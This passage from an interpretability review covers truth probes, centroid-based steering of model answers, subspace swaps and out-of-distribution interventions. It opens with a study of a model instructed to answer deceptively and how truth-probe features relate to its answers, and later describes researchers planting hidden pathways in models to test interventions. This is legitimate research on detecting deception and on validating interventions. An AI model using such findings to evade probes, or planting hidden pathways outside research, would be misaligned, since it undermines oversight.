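These results don't measure effects on the model's behaviour, because Acevedo and colleagues did not intervene while it was generating text. A change that ruins a probe may not change the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of this kind between probe and output in Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split embeddings into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them.

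Removing features that were high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's own score, however, shifted by 24% when the probe-only features were removed and by only 5% when the shared ones were. The gap in changed answers was much smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the rest (12% against 9%). The probe-only features therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but the change in the probe's score is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

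### Moving an embedding to another answer

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested how centroids affect a model's answers. Four models answered 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. There were 62 possible answers, each shared by many questions. At every layer, Rana averaged the embeddings of the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its reply, over all training questions that had received the same answer, right or wrong. A nearest-centroid rule on whitened embeddings then predicted which answer the model would give to questions about other people, places and films.

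Rana took the questions that each model had answered wrongly (between 121 and 233 per model) and changed the embedding at one layer to

$$h' = h+(c_{\text{right}}-c_{\text{given}}),$$

where $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centroid of the wrong answer. The model then wrote its reply as usual. The classifier's accuracy jumped within a single layer in all four models, and moves worked only from about that layer onwards.

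| Model | Layer of the jump | Classifier accuracy one layer earlier | Accuracy at the jump | Answers corrected by moves before the jump | Answers corrected by moves at 90% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 0–1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 0–1% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 0–1% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 0–1% | 83% |

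Moving embeddings the same distance in random directions changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. The right answer might have been easy to produce because it was already the model's second choice, so Rana also moved embeddings toward a third answer, chosen at random. At 90% of depth, the model gave that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, so the direction of the move largely determines the answer.

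Early moves are shorter because the centroids are closer together in early layers. The moves are 3% to 5% of the embedding's length at 20% of depth and 42% to 49% at 90%. Early moves still fail when they are lengthened, so their length does not explain the failure. In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana rescaled the moves to 17% of the embedding's length. They corrected 36% of wrong answers at layer 10, where accuracy jumps, and at most 2% at layers 3, 6 and 8. Even at 44%, the early moves corrected no more than 4% of wrong answers, the same as random moves.

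The 36% rate at layer 10 of 16 is better evidence that the model normally uses these centroids than the rates above 90%, because six layers still had to turn the altered embedding into a reply. The moves behind the higher rates were large and close to the output, so they could have written the answer's name into the embedding directly. Rana found that the classifier worked just as well after removing the output directions of all the answer words, but the moves used the full centroids. Repeating the moves without those directions would show how much of their effect depends on them.

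### Readable early, influential later

One layer before the jump, the classifier identified 28% to 35% of answers, compared with 6% to 8% when Rana shuffled them. So the embedding contained information about the answer, but moving the embedding along the centroid difference worked no better than a random move.

Rana suggests, but did not test, that the answer reaches the last token only at the jump and overwrites anything added before it. Because modules only add to an embedding, overwriting would mean adding enough to cancel or outweigh the earlier change. On this account, the early signal is a by-product. A person's name may suggest a country before the model has retrieved the fact, and a classifier can use that association. The model would retrieve the fact in the embeddings of other tokens, which the move leaves unchanged.

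Another possibility is that answers differ along one set of directions in early layers, while later layers respond to a different set. Rana used each layer's own centroids, so early moves would fail under either explanation. Adding a late layer's centroid difference to an early embedding might distinguish the two, since this should still fail if the model overwrites early changes. Until someone rules out such a mismatch, failed early moves, or weak steering effects like those in *ParaGeo*, do not show that a model makes no use of a property.

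Other studies also find that the layer where a property is easiest to decode is often not the layer where intervening has the largest effect. According to *LEACE* (2023), removing part of speech from BERT has its main effect at layer 11, while linear probes do best at earlier layers. Jiang found the opposite order in pretrained models, where probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where removal did the most damage.

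### Swaps and unrealistic embeddings

A swap inserts a component that the model produced for another real example, so its values are realistic by themselves. In distributed alignment search, a common version of the method, researchers train the subspace so that swapping it changes the output as they predict.

*The Confidence Manifold* moved Qwen2-7B's error rate between 61% and 52% by adding different amounts of a correctness probe's direction to its embeddings, while random directions changed it by less than a percentage point. Erasing the direction reduced a probe's detection to chance, but this is not an effect on the model's behaviour. Swaps worked best in subspaces of one to five dimensions.

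Combining components from two real embeddings can produce an unrealistic one. Suppose a class fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first example with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that, in real models, swaps and moves along a difference of means both take embeddings outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the unnatural part lies in the behavioural null-space. But it may also activate a pathway that ordinary text never activates, so that the model gives the predicted answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

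In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. On a task with "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from real embeddings did worse than chance at detecting successes that used a planted pathway. Their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning that these successes tended to lie closer to real embeddings than genuine ones did.

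Swaps in trained subspaces were especially vulnerable, because training searches for whatever changes the output. On the same task, 81% to 100% of the successful ones worked mainly through the planted pathway, except when Liu and Chen kept every neuron within its normal range. A difference between centroids is not found by such a search, which is a good reason to prefer it when it works.

Liu and Chen then looked for similar problems in the unmodified models. They restricted later neurons to their normal ranges and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. At most 0.2% of successful moves along a difference of means depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. This is reassuring about Rana's kind of intervention, although the models and tasks were different. However, the check is poor at detecting unusual combinations of activations when every neuron stays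 within its normal range. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with 80% to 94% of those where individual neurons left their normal range.
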